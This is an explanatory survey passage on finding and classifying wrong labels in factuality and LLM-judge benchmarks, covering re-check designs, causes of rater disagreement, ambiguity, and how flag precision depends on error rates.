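In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) hid the labels and included controls. They compared JEV, a cheap commercial service that returns a label and a probability without written reasoning, with GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model from September 2026. Both models judged questions from three benchmarks. On HaluEval, they judged whether the supplied evidence supports an answer, which is the closest of the three tasks to factuality rating. On RewardBench and JudgeBench, they judged which of two answers is better.

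From a subset of 990 items, the researchers re-checked all 163 on which at least one model contradicted the benchmark label. Only one model contradicted the label on 108 of these, and both did on the other 55. The researchers added 20 randomly chosen controls on which both models had matched the label, for a total of 183 items.

A member of Li and colleagues' team judged every item without seeing the benchmark label, the models' answers or the item's group. The researchers also shuffled the order of paired answers. The annotator could answer "cannot determine" on any item, and could accept both answers in a pair or neither. The team fixed these rules before annotation began.

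| | HaluEval | RewardBench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| **One model matched the label** | | | |
| GPT-6 right | 8 | 17 | 57 |
| JEV right | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| Undecided | 0 | 7 | 11 |
| **Both models contradicted the label** | | | |
| Models right | 24 | 5 | 1 |
| Label right | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Undecided | 1 | 5 | 10 |
| **Controls** | | | |
| Label right | 6 | 7 | 5 |
| Undecided | 0 | 0 | 2 |

In HaluEval, the evidence supported the models in 24 of the 26 cases where both models contradicted the label. In 23 of these, the answer was labelled hallucinated but the evidence supported it. The benchmark gives each question one answer meant to be correct and one meant to be hallucinated, and some of the answers meant to be hallucinated were evidently correct.

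Li and colleagues replaced 28 of the 240 HaluEval labels in the subset. JEV and GPT-6 disagreed with each other on only four of those 28 items. On the other 24, both models gave the same correct answer and the benchmark label was wrong, so re-checking only the models' disagreements would have missed these errors.

The corrections also reversed the models' ranking on these 240 answers. With the original labels, JEV scored 87.5% and GPT-6 86.7%. With the corrected labels, JEV scored 95.8% and GPT-6 98.3%. Both models agreed with 24 of the corrections, which raised each score by ten points. The ranking changed because of the other four, where JEV agreed with the original label and GPT-6 with the corrected one.

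On JudgeBench, by contrast, the re-check confirmed GPT-6's lead over JEV, which was 14.6 points with the original labels and 16.0 with the human decisions. In the cases where only one model matched the label, the adjudication favoured GPT-6 by 57 to 1.

The final decision was "undecided" on 23 of 91 JudgeBench items and 12 of 50 RewardBench items, both of which use paired answers, but on only 1 of 42 HaluEval items. A judge with a short piece of evidence and a definite question can nearly always reach an answer, while choosing the better of two acceptable answers is often a matter of taste.

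The study has weaknesses, some of which Li and colleagues acknowledge. The annotator belonged to the team and knew the study's purpose. The protocol called for a second human to judge every item, but a language model, Claude Fable 5.1, did this instead. One of the paper's authors made the final decision on the 39 items where Claude and the annotator disagreed, and the annotator's label stood on the rest. Any mistake that Claude and the annotator shared would therefore have gone unnoticed, which is the same problem the controls were meant to address.

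This matters most for RewardBench, where Claude and the annotator agreed on only 58% of items, compared with 93% for HaluEval. The HaluEval decisions are therefore more trustworthy, although two models and a person could all misread the same evidence.

The re-check also included too few controls. It overturned none of the 20 control labels, which is reassuring but doesn't rule out a substantial error rate. If 14% of the labels that both models matched were wrong, a random sample of 20 would contain no wrong labels about one time in twenty. Only six of the controls came from HaluEval, where both models matched the label on 204 answers. If 5% of those labels were wrong, the corrected scores would fall by about four points, to roughly 92% for JEV and 94% for GPT-6. Li and colleagues rightly describe their corrected scores as a test of how much the labels matter, not as new accuracy figures.

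If *n* controls, drawn at random from the agreed labels, contain no errors, the true error rate is probably below 3/*n*. So 60 error-free controls would rule out a rate much above 5%, and 300 would rule out one much above 1%. In the SAFE comparison, 60 error-free controls would have placed SAFE's accuracy between about 90% and 93%, ignoring sampling error in the 76 cases. With 3 errors among the 60, the interval for the error rate would run from about 2% to 14%, and SAFE's accuracy could be anywhere from 83% to 92%.

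## Sorting disagreements by cause

Re-checking a disputed claim improves its label, but the researcher also needs to know why the raters disagreed, because each cause requires a different fix. The researcher can correct the reference label after a human error and improve or replace the model rater after a model error. If the raters had different evidence or followed different rules, both labels may be right, and the researcher has to repeat the comparison with the same evidence and rules for both. If the claim is ambiguous, it has no single correct label.

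### A decision procedure

Four questions, asked in order, assign a disagreement to one of these five causes.

1. Did both raters have the same evidence? If not, label the claim once from each rater's evidence. If both original labels turn out right, the cause is different evidence.
2. Did both raters have the same rules? If not, apply each set of rules in turn. If both original labels turn out right, the cause is different labelling rules.
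3. Do careful people agree on the label under the benchmark's own evidence and rules? Two people label the claim separately and compare notes. If they still differ and neither has overlooked anything, the claim is ambiguous.
4. Does either rater's label differ from the one they agreed on? Each rater whose label differs made an error.

The order of the questions matters because someone who starts with question 4 will think a rater was careless when the rater never had the page that settles the claim or was following a stricter rule.

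If a search program was free to open a page but failed to find it, the cause of the disagreement is model error, even if the program correctly judged the pages it did find. "Different evidence" covers only sources that a rater could not use or was not allowed to use.

The examples below use the passage on Edith Parrow, which states that she joined the Carrick Observatory in 1954 and was deputy to its director from 1959 until she retired in 1970.

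| Claim | Human | Model | What the re-check finds | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She was director in the 1960s | supported | unsupported | The passage calls her the deputy | human error |
| She joined the observatory in 1959 | unsupported | supported | She joined in 1954 and became deputy in 1959 | model error |
| She married Hugh Vane | unsupported | supported | Only the model could search, and it found a marriage register | different evidence |
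| She worked at the observatory for 16 years | supported | unsupported | The human's rules allow subtraction, but the model's prompt requires an explicit statement | different rules |
| She helped to run the observatory in the 1960s | supported | unsupported | Careful readers differ on whether being a deputy is enough | ambiguous claim |

The disagreement over the 16-year claim would be a model error if the instructions had allowed both raters to subtract. Identifying the cause of the disagreement therefore requires seeing both sets of instructions.

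### Errors and ambiguity in 14 benchmarks

In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) sorted disagreements on a larger scale into mislabelled examples, ambiguous examples and model errors. They drew on 14 public benchmarks for judging whether a document supports a statement, in fields from news to medicine and law. A language model first discarded about 42% of the statements as too vague or subjective to check, and a text-matching filter removed some that nearly copied the document. This left 1,749 examples, split about equally between supported and unsupported.

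Each example took a person about four minutes to check, so the researchers used models to choose which ones to inspect. Four models (o3-mini, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 405B) labelled every example and explained their reasoning. At least one model contradicted the benchmark label in 40% of examples (about 700). GPT-4o-mini then judged whether the reasoning was complete, coherent and faithful to the document. People checked the 344 examples that met all three criteria.

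Two of the researchers examined each of these disagreements and judged whether the model's reasoning was correct and whether anything about it was debatable. If both found nothing debatable, they counted the benchmark label as wrong when they agreed the reasoning was correct, and counted a model error when they agreed it was incorrect. They classified all other cases as ambiguous, unless a second look showed that an annotator had made a mistake.

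Seo and colleagues found 117 mislabelled examples, 159 ambiguous ones and 68 model errors. Mislabelled examples made up at least 6.7% of the full collection and ambiguous ones at least 9.1%, since nobody inspected the other 1,405 labels. They warn against applying these percentages to the original benchmarks, because they had already filtered and rebalanced the data.

Models were plainly wrong in only a fifth of the inspected cases, but this understates how often they are wrong in disagreements generally. The tests had already discarded about half of the contradictions for weak reasoning, and many of those were probably model errors.

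The researchers corrected the 117 labels and moved the 159 ambiguous examples into a separate set, *GrayFacts*. The remaining 1,590 claims make up a new benchmark, *ClearFacts*.

### Four kinds of ambiguity

Seo and colleagues sorted the ambiguous examples by their main cause. A remaining 2.5% fitted none of the four kinds.

| Kind | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Contextual: the document is incomplete or indirect | 37.7% | The document describes a photographer called Richardson, and the claim names Terry Richardson |
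| Linguistic: the wording has more than one reasonable reading | 29.6% | A betting company said of an offensive tweet, "It was a joke, and no offense was meant", and the claim is that it apologised |
| Knowledge: the rater needs a fact from outside the document | 20.1% | A table of sounds in the Araona language includes the phonetic symbol ɲ, and the claim is that the language has the Spanish ñ |
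| Numerical: the answer depends on precision | 10.1% | The document gives the average weight of American men as 197.9 pounds, and the claim is "around 198" |

Some of these examples are more ambiguous than others. A rater seems to have little reason to reject "around 198" for 197.9, and a rounding rule would settle most cases like it. A rule on how much outside knowledge raters may use would also settle many of the knowledge cases. Rounding and knowledge cases make up 48 of the 159 examples, so better instructions might remove up to 30% of the ambiguity. The betting company's statement would remain difficult because readers can agree on what it says and still disagree about what counts as an apology.

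Most of the 68 model errors were failures of close reading. In 47%, the model missed a detail of the claim. For example, GPT-4o accepted that a motor-racing manager was his father's "youngest son", although the document did not give the order of birth. In another 37%, the model misinterpreted the evidence. The rest were overgeneralisations and numerical errors. For instance, o3-mini took the words "motion carries" in a council transcript as proof of a unanimous vote, and GPT-4o counted 13 patients in a group of 14.

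At least one of these errors is debatable. A news article describes a photographer creeping up on a lion and calls the lion "the hunter". A summary then says the camera's clicking alerted the lion to the hunter's presence. The researchers count o3-mini as wrong for taking "the hunter" to mean the photographer, but no other reading of that sentence makes sense.

### The effect on rankings

Seo and colleagues scored nine models before and after the changes, leaving out the four they had used to help find the problems. MiniCheck, a small model trained for this task, fell from second place to fifth. The table gives the top five by macro-F1, on a scale of 0 to 100. The two R1 models are versions of Qwen and Llama trained on the output of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1.

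| Model | Original data | Ambiguous claims removed (estimate) | Labels also corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.0 | 80 | 86.0 |
| o1 | 72.7 | 79 | 85.4 |
| R1-Qwen 32B | 70.8 | 77 | 82.9 |
| R1-Llama 70B | 69.7 | 76 | 81.7 |
| MiniCheck | 73.4 | 77 | 81.2 |

The published scores cover only the first and last stages, but we can estimate the middle one from the results on *GrayFacts*. If we treat macro-F1 as the share of matching labels, which is accurate to about a point here, MiniCheck matched about 1,284 of the 1,749 original labels. Its *GrayFacts* score and the share of claims it accepted there imply that about 60 of those matches were on ambiguous claims, which leaves about 1,224 matches on the other 1,590 claims, or 77%. The same calculation for o1 gives only 15 matches on ambiguous claims and 79% on the rest.

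MiniCheck went from 0.7 points ahead of o1 to about 2 behind when the ambiguous claims were removed, and then to 4.2 behind when the labels were corrected. The two changes contributed about equally to its fall relative to o1. With this many claims, a gap of 4.2 points is unlikely to be due to chance, but the half-point gap between MiniCheck and R1-Llama could easily be due to chance.

Guessing at random would match about half of the original labels in *GrayFacts*, but o1 matched fewer than a tenth. Seo and colleagues suggest that the low scores arise because the benchmarks treat ambiguous cases differently. The selection method probably matters more, because a claim could enter *GrayFacts* only if at least one of four similar models had contradicted its label. The results also imply that about 139 of the 159 labels were "unsupported". o1 accepted 86% of the claims and MiniCheck 56%, so MiniCheck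 scored better mainly because it rejected more claims.

### How far to trust the sorting

The annotators saw the model's reasoning and had to decide whether it was correct. They also knew that the model had contradicted the benchmark, because examples were chosen on that basis. Like the adjudicators in the study by Atasoy and colleagues, they could have been swayed by a persuasive explanation. The instructions also encouraged them to consult ChatGPT.

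In the first round, the two annotators agreed on only 52.4% of the examples. In 106 cases, one called the reasoning correct, the other called it incorrect, and both said nothing was debatable. At least one of them must have made a mistake or overlooked an ambiguity. The researchers reviewed these cases and revised some answers, but "ambiguous" remained the label for anything the annotators could not settle. Some of the 159 examples labeled ambiguous may therefore be unresolved human mistakes.

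The search for wrong labels also favoured some models over others. People inspected only labels that the four search models had disputed, so they missed any error that MiniCheck alone caught. An error that o1 caught was more likely to be inspected, because o1 and the four search models are all general-purpose language models working from the same prompt and tend to dispute the same labels. Excluding the four search models from the ranking reduces this advantage but does not remove it, so MiniCheck's fall in the ranking may be somewhat exaggerated.

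The three categories don't cover disagreements caused by different labelling rules. The researchers prompted the search models to accept a claim that the document strongly implies, even if the document doesn't state it. Each of the 14 benchmarks had its own instructions, and some may have been stricter. Under a stricter rule, a label that the researchers counted as an error could have been right.

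### Strict and lenient models

Two models given the same evidence and instructions can reject very different numbers of claims. In their audit of YouTube citations, Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello gave three models the same prompt and 11,943 claims. Depending on the subject area, GPT-5.2 rejected 12.2% to 18.7% of claims, Gemini 3 Flash rejected 3.8% to 6.0%, and Grok 4.1 Fast rejected 3.7% to 6.5%.

The models also had to give a reason for each rejection, which shows where the gap comes from. GPT-5.2 gave "overstated" as the reason for 60% to 66% of its rejections, while Gemini and Grok mostly rejected claims for including details not in the source. On general-knowledge questions, GPT-5.2 rejected 18.7% of claims and Gemini 6.0%. Excluding overstated claims, those figures fall to 7.4% and 5.6%.

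Most of the gap therefore comes from different thresholds for exaggeration. The prompt defined an overstated claim as one that exaggerates the certainty or scope of the evidence but didn't specify how much, so each model in effect applied its own threshold. Neither model is necessarily wrong on these claims. To get a meaningful error rate, a researcher has to set the threshold and include examples from both sides of it in the prompt.

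Instructions can change a model's strictness considerably. When Seo and colleagues gave o1 nine worked examples and told it to reject any claim containing information that was not in the document, it accepted 60% of the *GrayFacts* claims, down from 86%.

Strict ratings can also simply be wrong. In *Peerify*, Daghighfarsoodeh, Ebrahimi and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can check statements against scientific papers. As a control, they extracted 500 claims from the papers themselves, all of which should have been labeled "supported". They then inspected 150 mistakes, 30 from each of five models, including o4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5.

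In 83 cases, the model had the right passage but did not label the claim as supported because the passage omitted a small detail, such as an exact count. In 54, the search had missed the passage. The other 13 answers were malformed. A few of the 83 judgments may have been correct, since a model had extracted the claims and could have added a detail that was not in the passage.

### The same claims with different evidence

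The main part of *Peerify* shows how much the evidence source can matter. Daghighfarsoodeh and colleagues studied 800 claims that reviewers made about papers submitted to two machine-learning conferences. GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 labelled each claim twice, once from the discussion between authors and reviewers and once from the paper, and a person resolved any disagreements between the models.

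| Evidence | Supported | Partially supported | Not supported | Not determined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discussion with the authors | 217 | 310 | 189 | 84 |
| The paper itself | 207 | 93 | 141 | 359 |

The two sources led to the same label for only 175 claims, or 22%. Chance alone would produce about 20%, so kappa is close to zero. The labelling models were the same each time, so their skill can't explain the disagreement. The authors' replies show what they conceded or disputed, not what the paper contains. Scoring one set of labels against the other would therefore count hundreds of differences between the sources as labelling errors.

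In a milder case, Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello's models normally worked from text alone, so they would count a claim based on an on-screen chart as unsupported. When the researchers gave Gemini 3 Flash the videos for about 1,000 claims, half of which it had earlier rejected, it accepted 63%, a net gain of about 125. Some of this gain could come from the model giving a different answer on a second reading, but at least part of it probably came from new evidence in the videos.

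### A medical test with 834 disputed sections

*Beyond Majority Vote* (Cecil and Freedman, September 2026) examines errors that people miss. Cecil and Freedman collected chatbot answers to questions about cystic fibrosis and children's infectious diseases. Medical professionals, students in medical training and AI researchers checked each section of the answers, usually a short paragraph. GPT-5 checked the same sections separately.

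The researchers sent 834 sections for adjudication. The human annotators had disagreed on 402 of them. Another 389 were included only because GPT-5 had flagged an error. In 35 more, the researchers had told a chatbot to insert an error, and neither the annotators nor GPT-5 had reported one. The remaining eight contained errors that the annotators had found and GPT-5 had missed.

General practitioners judged every section from their own knowledge, and a separate group of fact-checkers had to find a published source. Of the 592 sections that GPT-5 had flagged in this pool, the doctors confirmed an error in 530 and the fact-checkers in 514. The published totals do not separate out the 389 sections that only GPT-5 had flagged. But even if every rejected flag was among those 389, the doctors confirmed 327 of them (84%) and the fact-checkers 311 (80%), so these are the minimums.

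These survival rates are probably too high as estimates of GPT-5's accuracy. The adjudicating doctors knew from the start that some reviewers had found problems. Those who saw no error, or were unsure, then read the reviewers' comments and answered again, with instructions to assume that the comments were correct. Across all 834 sections, 65% of the doctors' first judgments were that the section contained an error, and another 20% changed to that after the doctors read the comments.

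Some of those changes were improvements. One section listed ulcerative colitis as a cause of greasy stools, and the doctor saw nothing wrong with it. After reading GPT-5's comment that this disease usually doesn't affect fat absorption, the doctor agreed and explained why. But a doctor told to assume that a mistaken comment was right might have changed a correct answer just as readily.

When the reference includes only sections on which every annotator agreed, it contains six errors, and only 2% of GPT-5's flags look correct. Adding the doctors' decisions raises the figure to 90%. When Cecil and Freedman ran GPT-5 nine more times, the figure was still typically 82%, even though most of the new flags had not been adjudicated. Even this lower figure suggests that the annotators missed many errors.

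The adjudicators also disagreed with each other. Two doctors judged 114 of the sections and gave different answers on 22. The doctors and fact-checkers differed on about 27% of all sections. For example, a chatbot said that Rocky Mountain spotted fever, a tick-borne disease, can cause long-term fatigue and dizziness in teenagers. A fact-checker found no mention of this on major hospital websites and called it a fabrication, while a doctor accepted it as a possible complication for some patients. Here the decision procedure stops at its first question, because one person relied on clinical knowledge and the other on web pages.

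Different rules about what counts as an error explain some of the disagreements in a further test. The researchers applied the same method to *MedExpert*, an existing set of medical answers. GPT-5 found 65 possible errors that were missing from the original labels, and doctors confirmed 51 of them. The original annotators had focused on errors that could harm a patient, whereas the new adjudicators counted any incorrect information. Cecil and Freedman therefore say the result is not an audit of *MedExpert* under its own rules.

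### One label or a distribution

Some disagreement remains even when everyone has the same evidence and rules and reads carefully. On one view, this variation is information about the claim, and researchers should keep it. If six of ten careful readers think the betting company apologised and four do not, the label "supported" records only the majority's judgement. Scoring against that label also counts a model as wrong for giving an answer that 40% of readers would defend.

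Keeping the distribution is simple in principle. A model that answers "supported" scores 0.6 for this claim, and one that answers "unsupported" scores 0.4. A text's score can use the same shares. If all ten readers accept one claim, six accept another and none accept a third, the text scores 1.6 out of 3, or 53%, where majority labels would give it 67%. Cecil and Freedman do something similar in one analysis, counting a section as a third of an error if one of three adjudicators considers it wrong.

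The case against recording a distribution of ratings is that a benchmark is meant to measure whether an answer is right. An editor has to print a sentence or cut it, and a system that blocks unsupported statements has to block or allow each one. A model can also earn credit for a poor answer if careless raters gave the same one. If four of ten people skim the passage on Parrow and call her the director, the distribution will show "40% supported" for a claim that the passage rules out. Cecil and Freedman acknowledge that their data does not separate such mistakes from real differences of opinion.

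Another objection is the cost of hiring enough annotators. When two annotators disagree, their labels do little to show whether nearly everyone would accept the claim or whether it divides readers evenly. A useful estimate of the distribution of judgments may take ten or more annotators per claim, and most benchmarks have only one or two.

The objection about careless raters is persuasive for raw votes but much weaker once someone has sorted the disagreements by cause. A researcher can first correct the errors, match the evidence and clarify the rules, then pay for extra raters only on the claims that remain ambiguous. If *GrayFacts* is typical, about one claim in eleven will remain ambiguous.

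Removing ambiguous claims, as *ClearFacts* does, leaves claims that each have one answer and is a reasonable way to rank models. It is less suitable for measuring how factual real text is, because chatbots will keep producing ambiguous claims. Reporting a separate result for these claims keeps the main score clear and shows differences that the main score doesn't. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o1 gave the same label to 85% of claims in *ClearFacts*, but to only 69% of the ambiguous claims in *GrayFacts*.

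## Finding wrong labels in an existing benchmark

In the study by Seo and colleagues, a person needed about four minutes to check each example. At that rate, checking 10,000 labels would take one person more than 650 hours. Researchers looking for wrong labels in a large benchmark therefore have models rate every item first, then have people check only the labels that differ from the models' ratings. Each of these labels is called a flag, and the precision of a set of flags is the share of them that turn out to be wrong labels. Precision ranges from under a quarter to over nine tenths across studies.

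### How the method works

Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, a paper first posted in 2024, tested this approach on four data sets from the TRUE collection. MNBM contains machine-written summaries of news articles, BEGIN chatbot replies based on a passage, VitaminC claims based on edits to Wikipedia, and PAWS pairs of similarly worded sentences. In all four, the label records whether one text supports the other. The researchers drew 160 random examples from each data set and then took these steps:

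1. GPT-4 and PaLM 2, both from 2023, rated every example with four differently worded prompts. They answered 1 for supported or 0 for unsupported.
2. The researchers converted each answer into a probability that the text was supported, using the probability the model had given to the digit it chose. They averaged the eight results.
3. The label with the higher average became the ensemble's label (an ensemble is a group of raters whose answers are combined), and that average was its confidence.
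4. If the ensemble's label differed from the reference label, the example went to two experts. A project with less money would send only the confident conflicts, but checking them all showed how precision changes with confidence.
5. The experts labelled the examples separately and in random order, without seeing either the reference label or the models' label. They then discussed the examples on which they differed.
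6. The experts' decision became the corrected label. Where the ensemble had agreed with the reference label, that label stayed.

Suppose a benchmark labels the claim that Edith Parrow was director as "supported". With four prompts each, GPT-4 gives probabilities of support of 0.02, 0.05, 0.01 and 0.10, and PaLM 2 gives 0.03, 0.01, 0.20 and 0.06. The average is 0.06, so the ensemble labels the claim "unsupported" with 94% confidence. A 90% confidence threshold would flag the benchmark's label, but a 95% threshold would miss it.

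### Error rates in four data sets

The published percentages imply these counts, out of 160 examples in each data set:

| Data set | Labelled "supported" | Disputed by the models | Label errors | Precision | Error rate (lower bound) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNBM | 10.6% | 63 | 27 | 43% | 16.9% (11.6%) |
| BEGIN | 38.7% | 55 | 34 | 62% | 21.2% (15.8%) |
| VitaminC | 52.5% | 28 | 13 | 46% | 8.1% (4.4%) |
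| PAWS | 44.3% | 36 | 10 | 28% | 6.2% (3.0%) |

The lower bound is the bottom of a 95% confidence interval for the whole data set. It accounts for sampling error but not for mistakes by the experts.

Some of the errors are obvious. One BEGIN passage describes Hillary Clinton as the Democratic nominee for president in 2016, and the reply "She is the nominee in 2016" had the label "unsupported". In a PAWS pair labelled "supported", a man's "twin Charles" had become his "twin father Charles". About 58% of the corrections changed "unsupported" to "supported", and the rest did the reverse.

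Overall, the experts confirmed label errors in 84 of the 182 disputes (46%), so the reference labels were right slightly more often than the ensemble when the two disagreed. Across all 640 examples, the reference labels match the corrected labels 87% of the time, compared with 85% for the ensemble. The ensemble was good at finding suspicious labels, but replacing the reference labels with its own would not have improved the benchmark.

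The ensemble's flags were more precise when it was more confident, and over two thirds of those above 95% confidence were label errors. Nahum and colleagues divided the flags by confidence into five groups of similar size, two of them above 95%, so about 73 flags were above that level, including roughly 50 of the 84 errors. Of the other 109 or so flags, about 35, or a third, were errors. Checking only the flags above 95% would thus have cut the experts' work by 60% but missed about 40% of the errors they found. For a widely used benchmark, the less confident flags are also worth checking, because a random sample of labels from these data sets would contain far fewer errors.

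### Comparing the raters

Nahum and colleagues also paid Mechanical Turk workers to label 100 examples from each data set, with three workers per example. The table compares agreement within each group of raters, measured with a version of kappa for more than two raters.

| Raters compared | All examples they rated | Disputed examples only |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanical Turk workers | 0.07 | 0.00 |
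| GPT-4 with four prompts | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| PaLM 2 with four prompts | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| Four different models | 0.52 | 0.39 |
| Two experts, before discussion | – | 0.49 |
| Two experts, after discussion | – | 0.85 |

The workers agreed barely more than they would have by chance. A majority of them accepted 76% of the examples, about twice the share with the reference label "supported". Of the examples that all three workers accepted, 38% had "unsupported" as both the reference label and the corrected label.

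GPT-4's 0.71 measures how little its labels change when the wording of the prompt changes, though Nahum and colleagues conclude from these figures that GPT-4 and PaLM 2 approach the agreement of experts. All four answers come from the same model with the same training, so they can share the same errors. If GPT-4 treated "deputy" as "director" under every prompt, its four answers would agree and all be wrong. Two people can also make the same mistake, but they did not learn to read from identical material, so their agreement is better evidence that a label is right.

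In *When Do LLMs Actually Help With Data Quality?*, Shrestha (2026) found that a model can be highly consistent without being more accurate than a simple rule. The model decided whether pairs of product listings described the same item. When asked about 200 pairs five times each, it agreed with itself 99.7% of the time. On the full set of pairs, it scored an F1 of 0.948, compared with 0.950 for the rule.

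The experts' figures also come from harder material. They labelled 222 examples, selected because a model and the benchmark had disagreed, while GPT-4's 0.71 covers all 640. GPT-4's figure falls to 0.57 on the disputed examples. The row for four different models is the closest equivalent to two independent experts. Those models reached 0.39 on the disputed examples, compared with 0.49 for the experts before discussion.

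The kappa of 0.85 doesn't measure independent agreement either, because the experts had already discussed their labels. They disagreed on about 54 examples before the discussion and about 15 after it. The discussion probably improved the labels, since one expert often pointed out an inconsistency the other had missed, but any two people who talk until they agree will have a high kappa.

### Re-scoring the models

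Nahum and colleagues scored nine models against the original and the corrected labels. They ranked them by ROC AUC, which is the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen supported example than to a randomly chosen unsupported one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. These are five of the nine:

| Model | ROC AUC, original | ROC AUC, corrected | Rank | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, corrected |
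|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.81 | 0.93 | 3rd to 1st | 73% | 83% |
| NLI model | 0.93 | 0.91 | 1st to 2nd | 87% | 87% |
| PaLM 2 | 0.81 | 0.91 | 6th to 3rd | 71% | 81% |
| GPT-4o | 0.81 | 0.91 | 4th, unchanged | 74% | 83% |
| DeBERTa-v3 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 2nd to 8th | 76% | 73% |

The researchers trained DeBERTa-v3, a much smaller model, on other examples from the same four data sets. The NLI model is a version of DeBERTa already trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another.

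Only 84 labels changed, so the accuracy figures show roughly how often each model gave the corrected label. GPT-4 gained 10 points, or about 64 matches, so it must have given the corrected label on about 74 of the 84 examples and the original, wrong one on about 10. DeBERTa lost about 19 matches, so it gave the corrected label on about 32 and the original one on about 52.

Nahum and colleagues think DeBERTa learned to repeat the errors in its training labels. Of the examples whose labels changed, 58% were in fact supported, but DeBERTa answered "supported" for only 36%, about the same as for the other examples (35%). This suggests that training had taught it to expect too few supported examples. The way the errors were found could also have contributed to its fall in performance, as with MiniCheck.

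The change in ranking also depends on the measure. By accuracy, the small trained NLI model is still first of the nine models with the corrected labels, four points ahead of GPT-4, and DeBERTa falls from second to sixth instead of eighth. ROC AUC measures only whether a model's scores put examples in the right order, but a rater that assigns labels also needs the right cutoff between supported and unsupported, which accuracy takes into account.

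The researchers also tried correcting training labels without any human check. Reversing the labels that the ensemble confidently disagreed with improved the trained models' ROC AUC by up to 4%. This saves the cost of experts, but the researchers had used the same ensemble to select which test labels the experts could correct, so part of the gain may come from training the models to agree with the ensemble.

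### Possible biases in the design

Nobody re-checked the 458 of 640 reference labels that the ensemble agreed with. Re-checking only disagreements makes the estimated label error rate too low and the ensemble's measured accuracy too high. If 5% of those 458 labels were wrong, the overall error rate would be 16.7% instead of 13.1%, and the ensemble's accuracy would be 81% instead of 85%.

Models' scores can still rise when people check every example. Brunello, Curaba and colleagues (2026), in *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS*, reviewed all 275 validation examples of FOLIO, a data set of English sentences translated into formal logic, and found that 42.5% had a wrong translation. With corrected translations as the reference, the accuracy of three models rose by 11 to 23 points. Because the review covered every example, this gain can't result from checking only the labels a model had disputed. The models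 also received a corrected vocabulary of logical symbols for the second test, so the gain doesn't come entirely from better reference answers.

The two experts had co-written Nahum and colleagues' paper, so they had a reason to hope that the method would find errors. Hiding the labels reduced the risk of bias, but the experts knew that the models disputed the benchmark's labels and could sometimes guess which label came from which source. Only 17 of the MNBM examples were labeled "supported", for example, so in at least 46 of its 63 disputes, the benchmark's label must have been "unsupported" and the models' label "supported".

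The experts may also have been as lenient as the prompts. Under one prompt, the model should answer 0 if the text contradicts the source or is factually inconsistent with it, and 1 if it follows from the source or is consistent with it. A summary that adds a detail the article doesn't mention, but doesn't contradict the article, could get either answer, while under TRUE's rule it is unsupported. If the experts accepted such additions, they counted correct labels as errors, which would make both the error rate and the models' scores too high.

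However, discussion mostly made the experts stricter. Of about 39 labels that changed, 27 went from "supported" to "unsupported". Where most reference labels are "unsupported", this would usually favour the reference label. So the experts' involvement probably inflated the error rate somewhat, but the errors in the published examples are so obvious that bias is unlikely to explain most of the 84.

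A further experiment partly avoids the problem. SummEval is a set of summaries that crowd workers and experts had rated from 1 to 5 for an earlier project. Nahum and colleagues treated the crowd's median rating as the label to check and the experts' median as correct. When GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash differed from the crowd by more than one point, the models were closer to the experts more often than the crowd was, at every level of confidence. This result supports the method. It does not support the four error rates, because SummEval's users normally rely on the expert ratings.

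The Mechanical Turk workers needed only 50 approved tasks and a 97% approval rate, and the researchers rejected 49% of the work submitted. The researchers did not use these workers' labels to make the corrections, so the labels' poor quality affects neither the error rates nor the re-scoring, but it does make the models look better in comparison with people. The original annotators of MNBM, BEGIN and VitaminC had reported agreement of about 0.7 on kappa or a similar measure, compared with 0.07 for the workers. The SummEval crowd workers, who needed 10,000 approved tasks, reached 0.50, not far below the experts' 0.58. The 0.07 therefore reflects a lightly screened crowd and is weak evidence about the people who labelled these benchmarks.

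Finally, GPT-4 or PaLM 2 may have been trained on the published labels. A model that had memorised a wrong label would tend to repeat it, so the experts would never have seen that example. This would make the estimated error rate too low.

### A cybersecurity audit with few confirmed flags

Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, used a similar method on eight cybersecurity benchmarks with much less success. Ten models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, answered 48,662 questions. The researchers flagged 1,140 questions where at least half of the models with a readable answer chose the same answer and it differed from the reference.

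GPT-5.4, with a search tool restricted to authoritative security sources, checked 998 of the flags. It judged the reference answer wrong and the models right in 238 cases (23.8%, 95% confidence interval 21.3% to 26.6%), the reference answer right in 653, and both wrong in 16. The other 91 remained uncertain. Even if the reference answer was wrong in all 91, only 35% of the checked flags would be correct.

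In one confirmed error, a question asks for the total length of a packet with a 20-byte header and 32 bytes of data, and the reference answer is 60 instead of 52. Another is more debatable. The question asks for a severity rating of a software flaw, and the US National Vulnerability Database lists two official assessments, one matching the reference answer and the other matching the models' answer. GPT-5.4 judged the models' answer correct because the description of the flaw mentions only a loss of service, but an annotator who copied the database's own assessment had arguably followed the rules.

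Two people rechecked 50 of GPT-5.4's verdicts. They confirmed 46, found two mistaken, and could not settle the other two from the sources. GPT-5.4 was one of the ten models whose answers had produced the flags, so any bias toward its own answers would have raised the measured precision. The true precision is therefore unlikely to be much higher.

Berriche and colleagues warn that 23.8% is the precision of their flags, not the error rate of the benchmarks. The confirmed errors amount to about 0.5% of all questions, but nobody checked the unflagged ones.

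### Why flag precision varies

Precision depends on three quantities: the share of labels that are wrong (*w*), the share of wrong labels that the models flag (*d*), and the share of correct labels that they flag by mistake (*f*). Then

precision = *wd* / (*wd* + (1 − *w*)*f*)

Brunello and colleagues found that the model Gemma flagged only about 3% of the correct translations in FOLIO, where people had checked every example. In the table, *f* stays at 3%, the model is assumed to catch half of the wrong labels, and only the number of wrong labels varies.

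| Labels that are wrong | Precision of the flags |
|---|---|
| 42.5% (as in FOLIO) | 92% |
| 13% | 71% |
| 5% | 47% |
| 1% | 14% |

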